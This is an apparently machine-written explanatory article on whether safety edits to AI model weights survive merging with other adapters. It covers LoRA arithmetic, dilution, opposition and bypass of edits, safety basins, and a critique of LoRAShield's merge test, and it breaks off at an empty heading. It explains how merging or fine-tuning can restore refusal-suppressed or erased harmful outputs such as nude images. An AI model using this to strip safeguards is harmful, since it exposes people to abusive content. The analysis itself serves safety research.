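# Do safety edits to model weights survive merging with other adapters?

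## What are safety edits, adapters and merging?

A safety edit changes an AI model's weights, the numbers it computes with, so that the model no longer produces some kind of harmful output, such as pornographic images or instructions for a crime. Many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. People can then merge a model with other models, or with small add-ons called adapters, by using simple arithmetic to combine their weights into one model that has features of each. Most merges have a harmless purpose, such as putting an illustrator's style and a particular character into the same image generator. But a merge can alter the same weights that the safety edit changed, and the suppressed behaviour may come back.

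### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A neural network is a chain of layers. Most layers mainly multiply their input, a list of numbers x, by a matrix W and pass the product to the next step. The entries of these matrices make up most of the model's weights. Training adjusts the weights over a very large number of examples until the model's errors are small. Fine-tuning continues training for a shorter time on a narrower set of examples, such as medical questions or one artist's drawings. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The shared model that fine-tuning starts from is called the base model.

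Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each new variant takes up as much space as the base model. For GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020 with 175 billion weights, that came to 350 gigabytes a time. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way. They left each original matrix W₀ alone and trained only a correction to it, which they wrote as the product of two thin matrices:

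W = W₀ + αBA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, can be very small. For GPT-3 matrices where d and k are both 12,288, W₀ has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank 4 have about 98,000 between them. Hu and colleagues trained corrections of this size for only some of the matrices, which cut the file for each GPT-3 variant from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Such a file is an adapter, often called a LoRA after the method (low-rank adaptation).

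Researchers use α for two things. In the original method, it is part of a fixed scaling factor, α/r, which the trainer chooses. In discussions of merging, it is a multiplier that the user sets after training. At 0 the adapter has no effect, at 1 it has the strength its trainer intended, and at 0.5 the correction is half as large. Here α always means the user's multiplier, and B and A already include the trainer's scaling factor. Since BA has the same shape as W₀, the user can add the two and store the result as an ordinary matrix. Subtracting BA later restores the base model.

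### Where a safety edit can sit

An early safety edit used simple arithmetic on a model's weights. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) defined a task vector as the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the model it was tuned from. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small language model by today's standards, on toxic internet comments until a classifier marked 57% of its output as toxic. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original GPT-2 Large reduced the share of toxic output from 4.8% to 0.8%. Other safety edits use further training. Concept erasure, for example, retrains an image generator so that a word like "nude" leads to a neutral picture.

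GPT-2 with the toxic task vector subtracted is an example of editing the base model. Most work on image generators also edits the base model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *LoRAShield* that earlier erasure methods all modified the diffusion model (the main network, which turns random noise into a picture step by step) and left adapters untouched. Anyone who downloads an edited base model has all of its weights and can add any compatible adapter. They can also use an unedited copy instead, if one is in circulation, since an adapter will usually run on either.

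The edit may instead be part of a full fine-tuned model, such as a chat model that its developer trained to hold conversations and refuse dangerous requests. The downloader then gets the skill and the safety training mixed together in one set of weights. If the base model is also public, the downloader can subtract its weights from the chat model's to get the task vector, then scale that vector or add other task vectors to it. The subtraction does not separate the part that produces refusals from the part that produces good answers.

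A safety edit can also be made to an adapter. Chen and colleagues designed LoRAShield for websites where people share adapters. Someone who uploads an adapter trained on her own portraits can ask the site to edit it first, so that it will not generate nude pictures of her. The downloader then never gets the unedited adapter or the photographs used to train it, which is an advantage over an edited base model. But the downloader still chooses the base model, the strength α and any other adapters to load, and can switch off the safety checker that comes with many image generators.

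### Merging

Merging combines the weights of several trained models into one model without further training. An ensemble, by contrast, keeps all the models and pools their outputs each time, at many times the running cost. For each matrix in the network, the basic operation is

W = W₀ + α₁ΔW₁ + α₂ΔW₂ + …

or, in short, W₀ + Σ αᵢΔWᵢ. Each ΔWᵢ is one change to the base model. For an adapter it is the product BᵢAᵢ, and for a full fine-tuned model it is the part of the task vector that belongs to this matrix, so one formula covers both. The αᵢ are the merge coefficients, and their relative size is the merge ratio. A partner adapter, in what follows, is any adapter or task vector that someone merges with the edited one.

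The changes should start from the same base model. Two networks trained separately may do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so averaging them mixes unrelated parts. Models fine-tuned from one base keep the original order and stay close together. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives a bound that shows why closeness helps. If L limits how sharply the loss (the error measure used in training) can curve, the loss at the midpoint between two models exceeds the mean of their two losses by at most L/8 times the squared distance between them. The bound applies only to the loss, and a model with a low loss on ordinary text can still answer a request it should refuse.

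Two papers from 2022 are the usual starting points for merging. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times with different training settings, then averaged the weights instead of keeping only the best model. The plain average of all 72 classified 79.97% of the ImageNet test images correctly, slightly below the best single model at 80.38%. An average built up one model at a time, leaving out any that lowered accuracy on held-out images, reached 81.03%. In their paper on task vectors, Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of task vectors from different image tasks, with a common scaling factor, instead of averaging. The resulting model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised ones.

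Averaging and adding are easy to confuse, and the difference matters a good deal for a safety edit. In a weighted average the coefficients sum to 1. In a weighted sum they need not. Suppose that an edit lowers one weight from 1.0 to 0.6 and that a partner adapter raises the same weight from 1.0 to 1.2. The equal average is

1.0 + ½(−0.4) + ½(0.2) = 0.9

and only half of the edit's change is left. The sum with both coefficients at 1 is

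1.0 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8

in which the edit's change is there in full, with the partner's change on top of it. A little algebra shows how the two are related. Write θ₀ for all the weights of the base model and θᵢ for those of the i-th fine-tuned model. Then

θ₀ + Σ αᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀) = (1 − Σ αᵢ)θ₀ + Σ αᵢθᵢ

When the coefficients sum to 1, the base model cancels out and the merged model is a weighted average of the fine-tuned models. When they sum to 2, the base model has a coefficient of −1, and the merged model can lie well outside the range of the models being merged.

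Published papers use these names loosely, so the coefficients are a more reliable guide to how adapters were merged. Chen and colleagues describe their test with several adapters as "weight averaging" but set every coefficient to 1, which makes it a sum. The survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses "weighted averaging" for the plain mean, which gives every model equal weight.

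Adapters bring in a further ambiguity, because each one comes as two matrices. Somebody who wants the average of two adapters might average the B matrices, average the A matrices, and multiply the results:

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Averaging the finished products gives something else:

½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)

Averaging the factors B and A separately leaves each adapter's own change at a quarter of its strength, instead of the half it keeps when the products BA are averaged. It also adds two cross-terms that belong to neither adapter. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls these cross-terms "chimeric" because they join a B trained on one set of data to an A trained on another. They can be large enough to cancel the adapters' own changes. Multiplying both B and A by −1 leaves BA unchanged, so two adapters can have the same effect while their matrices have opposite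 signs. Averaging the factors of such a pair gives zero, although averaging their products would keep the effect at full strength.

Much of the work on this comes from federated learning, in which several institutions train adapters on private data and a server combines them. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) writes out both expressions for any number of adapters and treats the gap between them as an error. Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma (2024), in *Exact Aggregation for Federated and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, measured how much this error reduces accuracy. They combined adapters from three participants on a language model with 3 billion weights and tested the result on eight sets of commonsense questions. Averaging the factors gave 83.57% accuracy and averaging the products exactly gave 85.99%, against 86.37% for a single adapter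 trained on all the data. The loss is modest, but the task was benign, so the result does not show how the error would affect a safety edit.

The exact average of N adapters of rank r can have a rank as high as N times r, so it may not fit in a file of the original size. This is why people use the other average. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) describes the common remedy, which is to compute the exact average and keep only its r strongest components. This approximation could discard part of an edit.

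*LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the same two routes outside federated learning, with freely chosen coefficients. Concatenation, its term for the first route, gives α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂. Linear merging, its term for the second, applies the coefficients to the factors, so each adapter's own change is multiplied by its coefficient squared and the cross-terms by α₁α₂. Two teams that both report an even merge of two adapters may therefore have tested rather different models.

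Two refinements of the basic sum, TIES and DARE, recur in the experiments. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduced TIES, which keeps only the largest entries of each task vector, picks the sign with the larger total magnitude for each weight, and averages only the entries with that sign. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, which sets a random share p of each task vector's entries to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to keep the expected total the same. Another method then merges the resulting vectors.

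### How researchers score harm and usefulness

For language models, the usual measure of harm is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which the model complies. The judge that decides what counts as compliance is usually another language model that reads each request and reply, though some researchers use a trained classifier or a simple search for phrases of refusal. Judges differ in strictness and may disagree about whether a reply that begins "Sure" but contains nothing useful counts as compliance, so attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare. Rates measured before and after a merge can be compared more reliably if the requests and the judge stay the same. If the rate rises after the merge, that is harmful recovery, the return of a behaviour that an edit or safety training had suppressed.

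Image studies often run a nudity detector, such as NudeNet, over a batch of generated pictures. They also use CLIP, which turns images and text into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. The similarity is high when a picture matches a phrase, so successfully erasing "nude" should lower the similarity between the pictures and that word. When Chen and colleagues edited one adapter for the base model Stable Diffusion 1.5, the nudity score fell from 0.67 to 0.09, while the CLIP score fell only from 19.71 to 15.24. The two scores use very different scales, so a drop of four or five points on CLIP can accompany a large visible change. Detectors also make mistakes. When Chen and colleagues inspected the pictures, they found that NudeNet had wrongly flagged many of those from edited adapters.

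A harm score is of little use without a measure of benign utility, meaning how well the merged model still does the legitimate task it was meant for. Ilharco and colleagues compared their subtraction method with gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at predicting toxic text. Gradient ascent reduced toxic output to 0.0%, but it also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 16.4 to more than 10 billion, which left the model unusable. After subtraction, perplexity was 16.9.

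For image generators, the utility measures include CLIP similarity on harmless prompts, as well as FID and LPIPS, which measure how much the new pictures differ from the old ones. FID compares whole batches, LPIPS compares pictures in pairs, and a lower score on either means the pictures are closer. Chen and colleagues added a baseline by generating a second batch from the unedited adapter with different random starting noise. For the adapter just mentioned, the edit gave an FID of 56.44 and the change of noise alone gave 63.38, so the edit changed the pictures less than new noise did. Language models need tests that match their purpose. Yu and colleagues, for instance, use accuracy on mathematics problems for a mathematics model, the share of programs that pass their tests at the first attempt for a coding model, and the rate at which answers beat another model's for a general assistant.

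## Why can averaging weights bring back a behaviour that an edit removed?

Suppose that an adapter changes one of the base model's matrices by ΔW, and that a safety edit adds a further change, E. The edited adapter is then ΔW + E. Merging it with a partner adapter, ΔW₂, gives

W = W₀ + α₁(ΔW + E) + α₂ΔW₂

The merge multiplies the edit E by α₁ but leaves the base weights W₀ unscaled. If the base model learned to produce the harmful output during its original training, any α₁ below 1 weakens the edit's suppression of that output without weakening the underlying tendency.

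Averaging complete models has the same result. Each of N models fine-tuned from one base contains all of W₀, so their average does too. If only one of them contains E, averaging them equally reduces E to 1/N of its strength.

Whether merging brings the behaviour back depends on which weights contain the edit and the harmful behaviour. If the developer edited the base model, adding adapters leaves the edit E at full strength, but averaging the edited model with an unedited one halves it. If the harmful behaviour came from the adapter, α₁ scales down both the behaviour and the edit, so the weakened edit has less to suppress.

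### Dilution, opposition and bypass

Let s(W) be a score that is high when a model with weights W tends to produce the harmful output. For small changes to the weights, the score is roughly linear:

s(W₀ + Δ) ≈ s(W₀) + ⟨g, Δ⟩

Here g contains the rate at which the score rises as each weight increases, and ⟨g, Δ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in g and Δ. For an edit that works, ⟨g, E⟩ is negative. In the merged model, the edit contributes α₁⟨g, E⟩ to the score and the partner contributes α₂⟨g, ΔW₂⟩.

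The behaviour can return by three routes. Dilution happens when α₁ is so small that too little of the edit remains to keep the score down, even if the partner has nothing to do with the behaviour. Opposition happens when the partner pushes the weights in the opposite direction to the edit and cancels part of it. Bypass happens when the partner raises the score through a different direction in weight space, so the edit remains but is no longer enough. For example, if an edit stops the word "nude" from producing nude pictures, a partner could oppose the edit by restoring that link, or bypass it by linking similar pictures to other words.

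Opposition and bypass can be separated by splitting the partner's change into two parts:

ΔW₂ = −cE + R, with ⟨E, R⟩ = 0

The condition means that R is at right angles to E. The partner's effect on the score is then −c⟨g, E⟩ + ⟨g, R⟩. Since ⟨g, E⟩ is negative, the first term raises the score whenever c is positive, which is the opposition. The second term, if positive, is the bypass. It is quite easy to find c by comparing the partner's weights with the edit. The bypass is harder to find because R includes everything else the partner learned, most of it probably harmless.

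### A worked example

In this invented example, the base model contributes +1.0 to the behaviour score, the edit contributes −1.2, and the behaviour becomes visible when the score is above 0.35. The adapter that carries the edit has no other effect on the score.

| Merge | Calculation | Score | Behaviour visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited adapter alone | 1.0 − 1.2 | −0.2 | No |
| Equal average with a neutral adapter | 1.0 − 0.6 + 0 | 0.4 | Yes |
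| Equal average with a partner of +0.5 | 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.25 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Full-strength sum with a partner of +0.5 | 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.5 | 0.3 | No |
| Full-strength sum with a partner of +0.6 | 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes |

Averaging with the neutral adapter brings the behaviour back, even though that adapter does nothing to encourage it. The +0.5 partner does encourage the behaviour, but adding that partner at full strength leaves the behaviour hidden. Predicting the result therefore requires knowing the coefficients as well as the partner.

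With a neutral partner, the behaviour returns once the edit's coefficient falls below (1.0 − 0.35)/1.2, or about 0.54. A stronger edit can be diluted further before this happens. An edit of −2.0 would survive an equal average of three models, with a score of 0.33, but not of four, with a score of 0.5. These scores don't measure how much usefulness the model would lose from such an edit.

### When every model in the average is safe

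The model with the neutral adapter was never a safe model. Its adapter leaves the base model's tendency alone, so on its own it scores 1.0, and the average of 0.4 lies halfway between 1.0 and the edited model's −0.2. If the score really is linear, this is the only way for a true average to become unsafe. Take models θ₁ to θ_N and weights wᵢ that are never negative and sum to 1. Then

s(Σ wᵢθᵢ) = Σ wᵢs(θᵢ) ≤ the highest of the s(θᵢ)

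An average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it. If every model is below 0.35, so is their average, whatever the ratio.

Adding two changes at full strength gives no such guarantee. The merged model's score is then s₁ + s₂ − s₀, where s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the two fine-tuned models and s₀ is the score of the base. Suppose the base is a well-behaved chat model that scores −0.4, and two adapters each raise the score to 0.2. Each fine-tuned model is under the threshold, but the merged model scores 0.8.

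If the score is linear in the weights, a true average of two safe models is also safe. This holds even if the rate of harmful answers jumps from almost nothing to almost 100% as the score passes a threshold. Averages of safe models are always safe only if the safe region is convex, meaning that every straight line between two safe models passes only through safe models. Two models that suppress the same behaviour by different means might not meet this condition. Their average contains half of each edit, and if half an edit does nothing, the behaviour returns.

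Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) rely on something like the averaging argument in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. They blended chat models with their own base models to make them less overconfident, and they argue that no blend can be less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. Their measurements come close to supporting this. On ToxiGen, a test built on machine-written hate speech, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.3 for safety, and the nine blends scored slightly worse, between 57.8 and 59.3. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, an equal blend of Gemma-3-12B scored 58.8, against 56.2 for the base model and 56.4 for the chat model. These gaps are small and may be partly noise, but they are also what we would expect if the score followed a slight curve, rather than a straight line, as the blend changed.

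The effect can be much larger when someone designs the models to cause it. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes an attack that hides components in individually safe models. After merging, the models gave harmful responses up to 85.4% of the time. A sum could produce this result even if the score were linear in the weights, but a true average could not, so an attack that works on true averages has to exploit nonlinearity. Accidental cases are harder to rule out than to find because, as Song and Zheng point out, nobody can test a merged model on every possible input.

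### Safety basins

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to map the safe region. They moved all the weights of each of four chat models in a random direction, in steps scaled to the size of each layer's weights. At every step they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance. Each model kept refusing over a range of changes, which they called a safety basin, and beyond that range its safety collapsed abruptly. Scores on algebra, history and foreign policy questions changed more gradually.

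A linear score would explain the basin's flat floor, because a random direction has almost no overlap with g. It would not explain walls on both sides, because moving one way along a line should make the model less safe and moving the other way safer. Part of the outer wall probably comes from the measurement. When the change reached half the size of the layers' weights, Llama-2-7B-chat produced gibberish, which a search for refusal phrases counts as compliance. But with a change half as large, in one of the two directions, the model still wrote fluently and complied with a request it had previously refused. The basin also appeared when a trained classifier replaced the phrase search.

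Partner adapters are not random directions, however. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on ten harmful examples, its attack success rate on 520 requests rose from 0.2% to 85.2%. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the weights of an unaligned Llama-2-7B from those of the aligned version to get an alignment direction, which corresponds to E for a whole chat model. They then got a set of harmful directions by fine-tuning on 10 to 500 harmful examples. The model stayed safe under large changes along the alignment direction but became unsafe after much smaller changes along a harmful direction, so they describe the basin as narrow.

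Their figures are also weak evidence that harmful fine-tuning mainly bypasses the safety training rather than reversing it. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Between the alignment direction and the harmful ones it averaged about 0.0006, but it should be clearly negative if harmful fine-tuning worked mainly by reversal. The evidence is weak because almost any two directions are nearly at right angles in a space with billions of dimensions, and a cosine taken over all the weights can miss opposition in the few that matter most for refusal.

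In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) selected the examples with the largest gradients from a harmless set of instructions and answers. These are the examples that pull hardest on the model's weights. They compared the gradients with the direction from the aligned model back to the pretrained one, using only the 1,000 dimensions that alignment had changed most. In one part of the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the cosine similarity was 0.119, against 0.104 for examples with moderate gradients. The middle layers showed no such difference. This suggests that high-gradient examples pull somewhat against alignment, but the effect is modest, and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it appeared in different parts of the final layer.

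The effect on safety was larger. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 20% of examples with the largest gradients raised its attack success rate from 2.1% to 18.4%, and a measure of the basin's average depth along random directions fell from 78.5 to 48.8. Fine-tuning on moderate-gradient examples raised the attack success rate only to 5.8%. Bach and colleagues link the difference to elasticity, the tendency of aligned models to return towards their pretrained behaviour under further training. They trained the chat model directly, so the result does not prove that merging a separately trained adapter would do the same, but it makes it unsafe to assume that an adapter trained on harmless data won't affect safety.

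### Scaling the safety change directly

A simpler test of dilution is to leave out the partner and vary only the coefficient of the safety change. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, did this with small transformers trained on an artificial language. They first taught the models to follow instructions, then to return a null answer when an instruction was unsafe. Writing W_IT for the weights before the safety training and ΔW_S for the change it made, they tested

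W_IT + αΔW_S

As α rose from 0 to 1 and beyond, the model's internal responses to safe and unsafe inputs moved further apart, while its behaviour on safe inputs stayed much the same. Raising α above 1 also made the model trained with the weakest safety method more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a refusal. ΔW_S acted mainly on unsafe inputs, and Llama models showed similar signs. These results fit the dilution account well. Safety training had added a small, specialised change but left the underlying ability in the model, so turning down the change exposed that ability again.

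In larger models the loss is not always gradual. Peng and colleagues interpolated linearly between the weights of Llama-2-7B's base and chat versions and found that safety was flat near the chat model, so a little dilution did not reduce it. But when Hu and colleagues gave the base model just 10% of the weight in a blend, Gemma-3-12B's ToxiGen score fell from 86.4 to 58.2. A linear decline would have been about 4 points. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 82.8 to 58.1, which was already below that of its base model.

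These results are compatible because refusing a dangerous request and scoring well on a hate-speech test are different behaviours. In the terms of the worked example, refusal in Llama-2 had a wide margin below its threshold, while the behaviour that ToxiGen measures had hardly any. Gemma's ToxiGen score was the same, 43.2, for the base model and the three blends closest to it, which suggests that the test could not detect changes in that range. Either way, the safe coefficient for one behaviour is a poor guide to the safe coefficient for another.

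### What merging keeps and what it loses

In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) proposed that, as a general rule, averaging models' weights preserves what the models share and loses what only one of them has learned. To test this, they fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and planted a shortcut in each copy's training data. In one copy's data, for instance, the order of two special tokens revealed the answer. Averaging six copies with different shortcuts produced a model that judged ordinary reviews slightly better than the individual copies did, but did little better than chance at using the shortcuts. When two copies shared a shortcut, their average mostly kept it.

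Averaging also preserved memorised text much better when every model had seen it. Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2 on 3,000 news articles each, of which 1,000 were common to all three. On their measure, a lower score means more memorisation, and the original GPT-2 scores 1.00. Each copy scored 0.22 on the articles it had seen. The model made by averaging the three copies' weights scored about 0.66 on articles that only one copy had seen, but 0.24 on the common ones.

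They presented this forgetting as a benefit, a way to remove biases and private data with little compute. Song and Zheng likewise report that averaging can remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in one of the models. The same rule works against safety edits, because usually only one model has the edit, while all of them share the suppressed ability, inherited from the base model. Merging therefore tends to lose the edit and keep the ability. But if every model in the average contains the same edit, the coefficients of its copies add up to 1 and the edit survives in full.

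One of the BERT experiments also shows on a small scale how averaging two good models can produce a worse one. The first copy had learned to rely on a special token wherever it appeared, and the second to rely on it only when another token was also present. Both rules gave the right answer on the second copy's test examples, so both copies did almost perfectly on them. But part of the way between the two sets of weights, accuracy dropped as one rule gave way to the other. Two models that suppress a behaviour by different means are in the same situation, although a pair of film-review classifiers is weak evidence about refusal in a large chat model.

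Later work has confirmed the main rule in other settings. In *Forgetting of Task-Specific Knowledge in Model Merging-Based Continual Learning*, Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025) trained image classifiers on images with small patches of colour or noise that revealed the correct class. A model's use of its patch decayed quickly when it was merged with a model trained on the other kind, but held up well when both had learned the same one. Merging caused less loss when the second model's training started from the first model, rather than separately, but the use of unshared patches still faded fast.

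*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for adapters on large language models. They used adapters trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, which also make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, a side effect known as emergent misalignment. Merging a medical adapter with a financial one kept 83% to 96% of the broad misalignment at every ratio they tried, while merging the same kind of adapter equally with a benign one left about 1%. The benign merge made the model safer because it diluted a harmful behaviour, but the same dilution could weaken the protection that a safety edit adds.

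The equal merge removed nearly all of the misalignment, which suggests a threshold, as in the worked example. An equal merge halves the adapter's weights, so a linear relation between weights and misalignment would have left about half of the misalignment. The partner's content mattered little as long as it lacked the misalignment. Random adapters gave the same pattern, and so did diluting the adapter by shrinking its weights without a partner.

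Zhou and Rodolà also found that an adapter's trained behaviour outlasted its side effect. On Qwen2.5-14B, with the medical adapter at a coefficient of 0.6 and the benign one at 0.4, 37% of the bad medical advice remained but only 10% of the broader misalignment. The same coefficient scaled both, so they must differ in how the adapter stores them. When the researchers kept only a random 60% of the adapter's weight changes, about 30% of the bad medical advice survived and no more than about 10% of the broader misalignment, which suggests that the adapter stores the trained behaviour more redundantly. A safety edit is usually a trained behaviour too, so it may fade at the slower rate, as the medical advice did. That would help only in unequal merges, because none of the five merging rules they tried preserved either behaviour in an equal mix with the benign adapter.

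## Do edited image adapters stay safe when combined with other adapters?

The most direct evidence comes from LoRAShield, the method for editing adapters before a website publishes them. Chen and colleagues merged one edited adapter with five types of partner adapter. The nudity score never rose above 0.08, compared with up to 0.70 for the same adapter without the edit, and they conclude that the edit is stable under merging. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy. Four of the five partners made nude pictures much rarer even without the edit, and Chen and colleagues added every adapter at full strength, so the merge did not dilute the edit.

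### The owner, the platform and the misuser

LoRAShield assumes that an adapter's owner asks a platform to edit it, and that a misuser downloads the edited version and can combine it with anything, but never gets the original. The platform doesn't have the owner's training images. It may receive thousands of adapters in a short time, so the edit has to be quick and automatic.

Chen and colleagues consider four things a misuser might do: reword the prompt, merge the adapter with one that supplies the missing content, move it to another base model, or train it further on harmful pictures. They tested only the first two. They assume the misuser wants convincing pictures, and they expect an incompatible base model to reduce picture quality and further training to damage the adapter's intended function. The argument about base models is only partly convincing, since many base models are closely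 related and an adapter made for one often works well on another. They offer no experiment to support the claim about further training. They concede that a determined misuser could train a new adapter on pictures made with the edited one, so they aim to make misuse harder rather than impossible.

### How LoRAShield edits an adapter

The edit acts on cross-attention, the part of an image generator that connects the words of the prompt to regions of the picture. The generator represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. It multiplies the embedding by one matrix to get a key, which determines how much each region responds to the word, and by another to get a value, which is the information the region receives. LoRAShield changes what the adapter adds to these two matrices.

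Let cₜ be the embedding of an unwanted word, such as "nude", and c the embedding of a safe alternative. Write W for one of the base model's matrices, ΔW for the original adapter's change to it and ΔŴ for the edited one. In simplified form, the edit looks for the ΔŴ that minimises

‖cₜ(W + αΔŴ) − c(W + αΔW)‖²

The first product is what the edited model computes for the unwanted word, and the second is what the unedited model computes for the safe one. When the two match, "nude" has the same effect on the picture as its replacement. The base model's matrix W appears in both products, so the edited adapter has to cancel both the base model's response to "nude" and anything the original adapter added. The base model can still draw nude figures, and the edit suppresses that ability only while the adapter is loaded at sufficient strength.

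Matching the two products could also ruin the adapter for ordinary use, so Chen and colleagues add a penalty, ‖ΔŴ − ΔW‖², which grows as the edited adapter moves away from the original.

An edit built around one word may miss its near-synonyms. To cover them, the edit should work for every embedding within a small distance of cₜ, but searching for the worst one at every step would be slow. Chen and colleagues perturb the weights instead. A little algebra shows why this can work. If M is the matrix W + αΔŴ and ĉ is a nearby embedding, then

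ĉM = cₜ(M + δ), where δ = cₜᵀ(ĉ − cₜ)M / ‖cₜ‖²

Changing the word slightly therefore has the same effect as changing the weights slightly. At each of ten editing steps, the algorithm shifts the weights in the direction that most weakens the match, then calculates the next update from the shifted weights.

There is no particular reason to expect this training to protect against a partner adapter. Both the training and a partner shift the weights, but the shifts in training stand in for synonyms and are small. The algorithm gets them by multiplying the gradient by just 0.00001, and Chen and colleagues do not compare them with the change that a partner makes at full strength.

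To cover more distant synonyms, they ask a language model for five synonyms of the unwanted word and five antonyms to use as the safe alternatives. If a word has no antonym, they use the embedding of an empty prompt instead.

The algorithm updates ΔŴ as a whole. Updating the thin matrices B and A separately is less stable because each one's entries can amplify errors in the other's gradient. The edited matrix no longer has low rank, so LoRAShield then applies singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components in order of size. It keeps the r largest components and splits them into a new B and A, so the file format stays the same. No other matrix of rank r is closer to the edited one, but the edit may not work equally well after this step.

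LoRAShield takes about 14 seconds and 0.23 gigabytes of graphics memory per adapter. Chen and colleagues report that five earlier erasure methods take between about 350 and 29,700 seconds. A version of LoRAShield for the newer Stable Diffusion 3 takes about 30 seconds and nearly one gigabyte.

### The merge test

For the merge test, Chen and colleagues used an adapter for a 3D-rendering style, with "nude" as the erased concept and a popular fine-tuned variant of Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the base model. The adapters they merged with it came from a public sharing site. One changes how much clothing the figures wear, and the others add painted backgrounds, traditional costume, a particular pose and a celebrity's likeness. In the table, the CLIP columns measure how similar the pictures are to the erased concept. Lower is better in every column.

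| Partner | Nudity, unedited | Nudity, edited | CLIP, unedited | CLIP, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.02 | 20.43 | 15.53 |
| Clothing adjustment | 0.70 | 0.08 | 20.60 | 15.36 |
| Background | 0.22 | 0.02 | 16.39 | 14.11 |
| Traditional costume | 0.10 | 0.06 | 15.11 | 13.77 |
| Pose | 0.06 | 0.00 | 14.99 | 13.64 |
| Celebrity likeness | 0.06 | 0.00 | 13.81 | 12.72 |

The edited adapter scores lower than the unedited one in every row. How much we can conclude about merging from this depends on how the merge changed the edit and whether the other adapters had any effect that could counteract it.

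The merge added the adapters together with every coefficient at 1, so the edit stayed at full strength in every row of the table. The table therefore tests only whether a partner adapter can oppose or bypass the edit. Chen and colleagues' only result on dilution comes from a separate sweep of the edited adapter's coefficient, with no partner present.

Low nudity scores in these rows reflect the partner adapter more than the edit. Adding the background partner to the unedited adapter cut its score from 0.63 to 0.22, and the costume, pose and celebrity partners cut it to 0.10 or less. With the pose partner, the unedited adapter scored 0.06, so the edit could lower the score by at most 0.06, compared with the 0.61 drop it produced without a partner.

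The costume partner made nudity much rarer in the unedited adapter but raised the edited adapter's score from 0.02 to 0.06. Some of this may be detector error. With this partner, the edit made a difference of only 0.04.

The clothing adapter was the only partner that pushed towards the erased concept. Chen and colleagues' description suggests that it should reduce clothing at the strength they used. With this partner, the edited adapter's score rose from 0.02 to 0.08. If the score is the share of pictures flagged and they used their usual batch of 500, that would be about 40 flagged pictures instead of 10. The increase is probably real, because the score stayed between 0.00 and 0.03 when Chen and colleagues varied the edit's settings on the same adapter and base model without a partner.

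The same partner raised the unedited adapter's score by 0.07, almost the same amount. That would be consistent with the partner adding a little nudity itself and leaving the edit intact. But the partner's effect was small, so this result doesn't show what a stronger one would do. Chen and colleagues' threat model includes an adapter that unlocks sexual content, and the clothing partner is the closest to that in the table. They report no partner trained on the erased concept itself, although that is the obvious choice for anyone trying to restore it.

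It is unclear whether each row of the table combines the style adapter with one partner, as I have read the labels here, or adds another partner to the row above.

The edited adapter's CLIP scores fall steadily from the first row to the last, which would fit each row adding another adapter to the ones before it. If so, the last row is a sum of six adapters at full strength, and its pictures may keep little of the original style. Chen and colleagues don't measure how well the merged models work on harmless prompts, so a low nudity score could come from unusable pictures.

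The merge test also used a favourable adapter and base model. Chen and colleagues measured nudity after editing for two style adapters on three base models, and the merge test used the combination with the lowest score. The other five scored between 0.06 and 0.13 before any merging. The team also erased "bloody" from adapters for a cat and for a politician's portrait, but did not repeat the merge test for that concept.

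There is also no evidence that training against weight perturbations helps. Chen and colleagues compared versions of LoRAShield with and without it, but only on unmerged adapters. The nudity score was 0.02 and the CLIP score 14.60 with neither the perturbations nor the synonyms, compared with 0.00 and 14.20 with both. Elsewhere in the paper, the full method scores 0.02 and 15.53 on the same adapter and base model, so the improvement is no larger than the variation between the paper's measurements. Nearly all of the effect seems to come from the basic matching of one word to another.

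### How a partner could get round the edit

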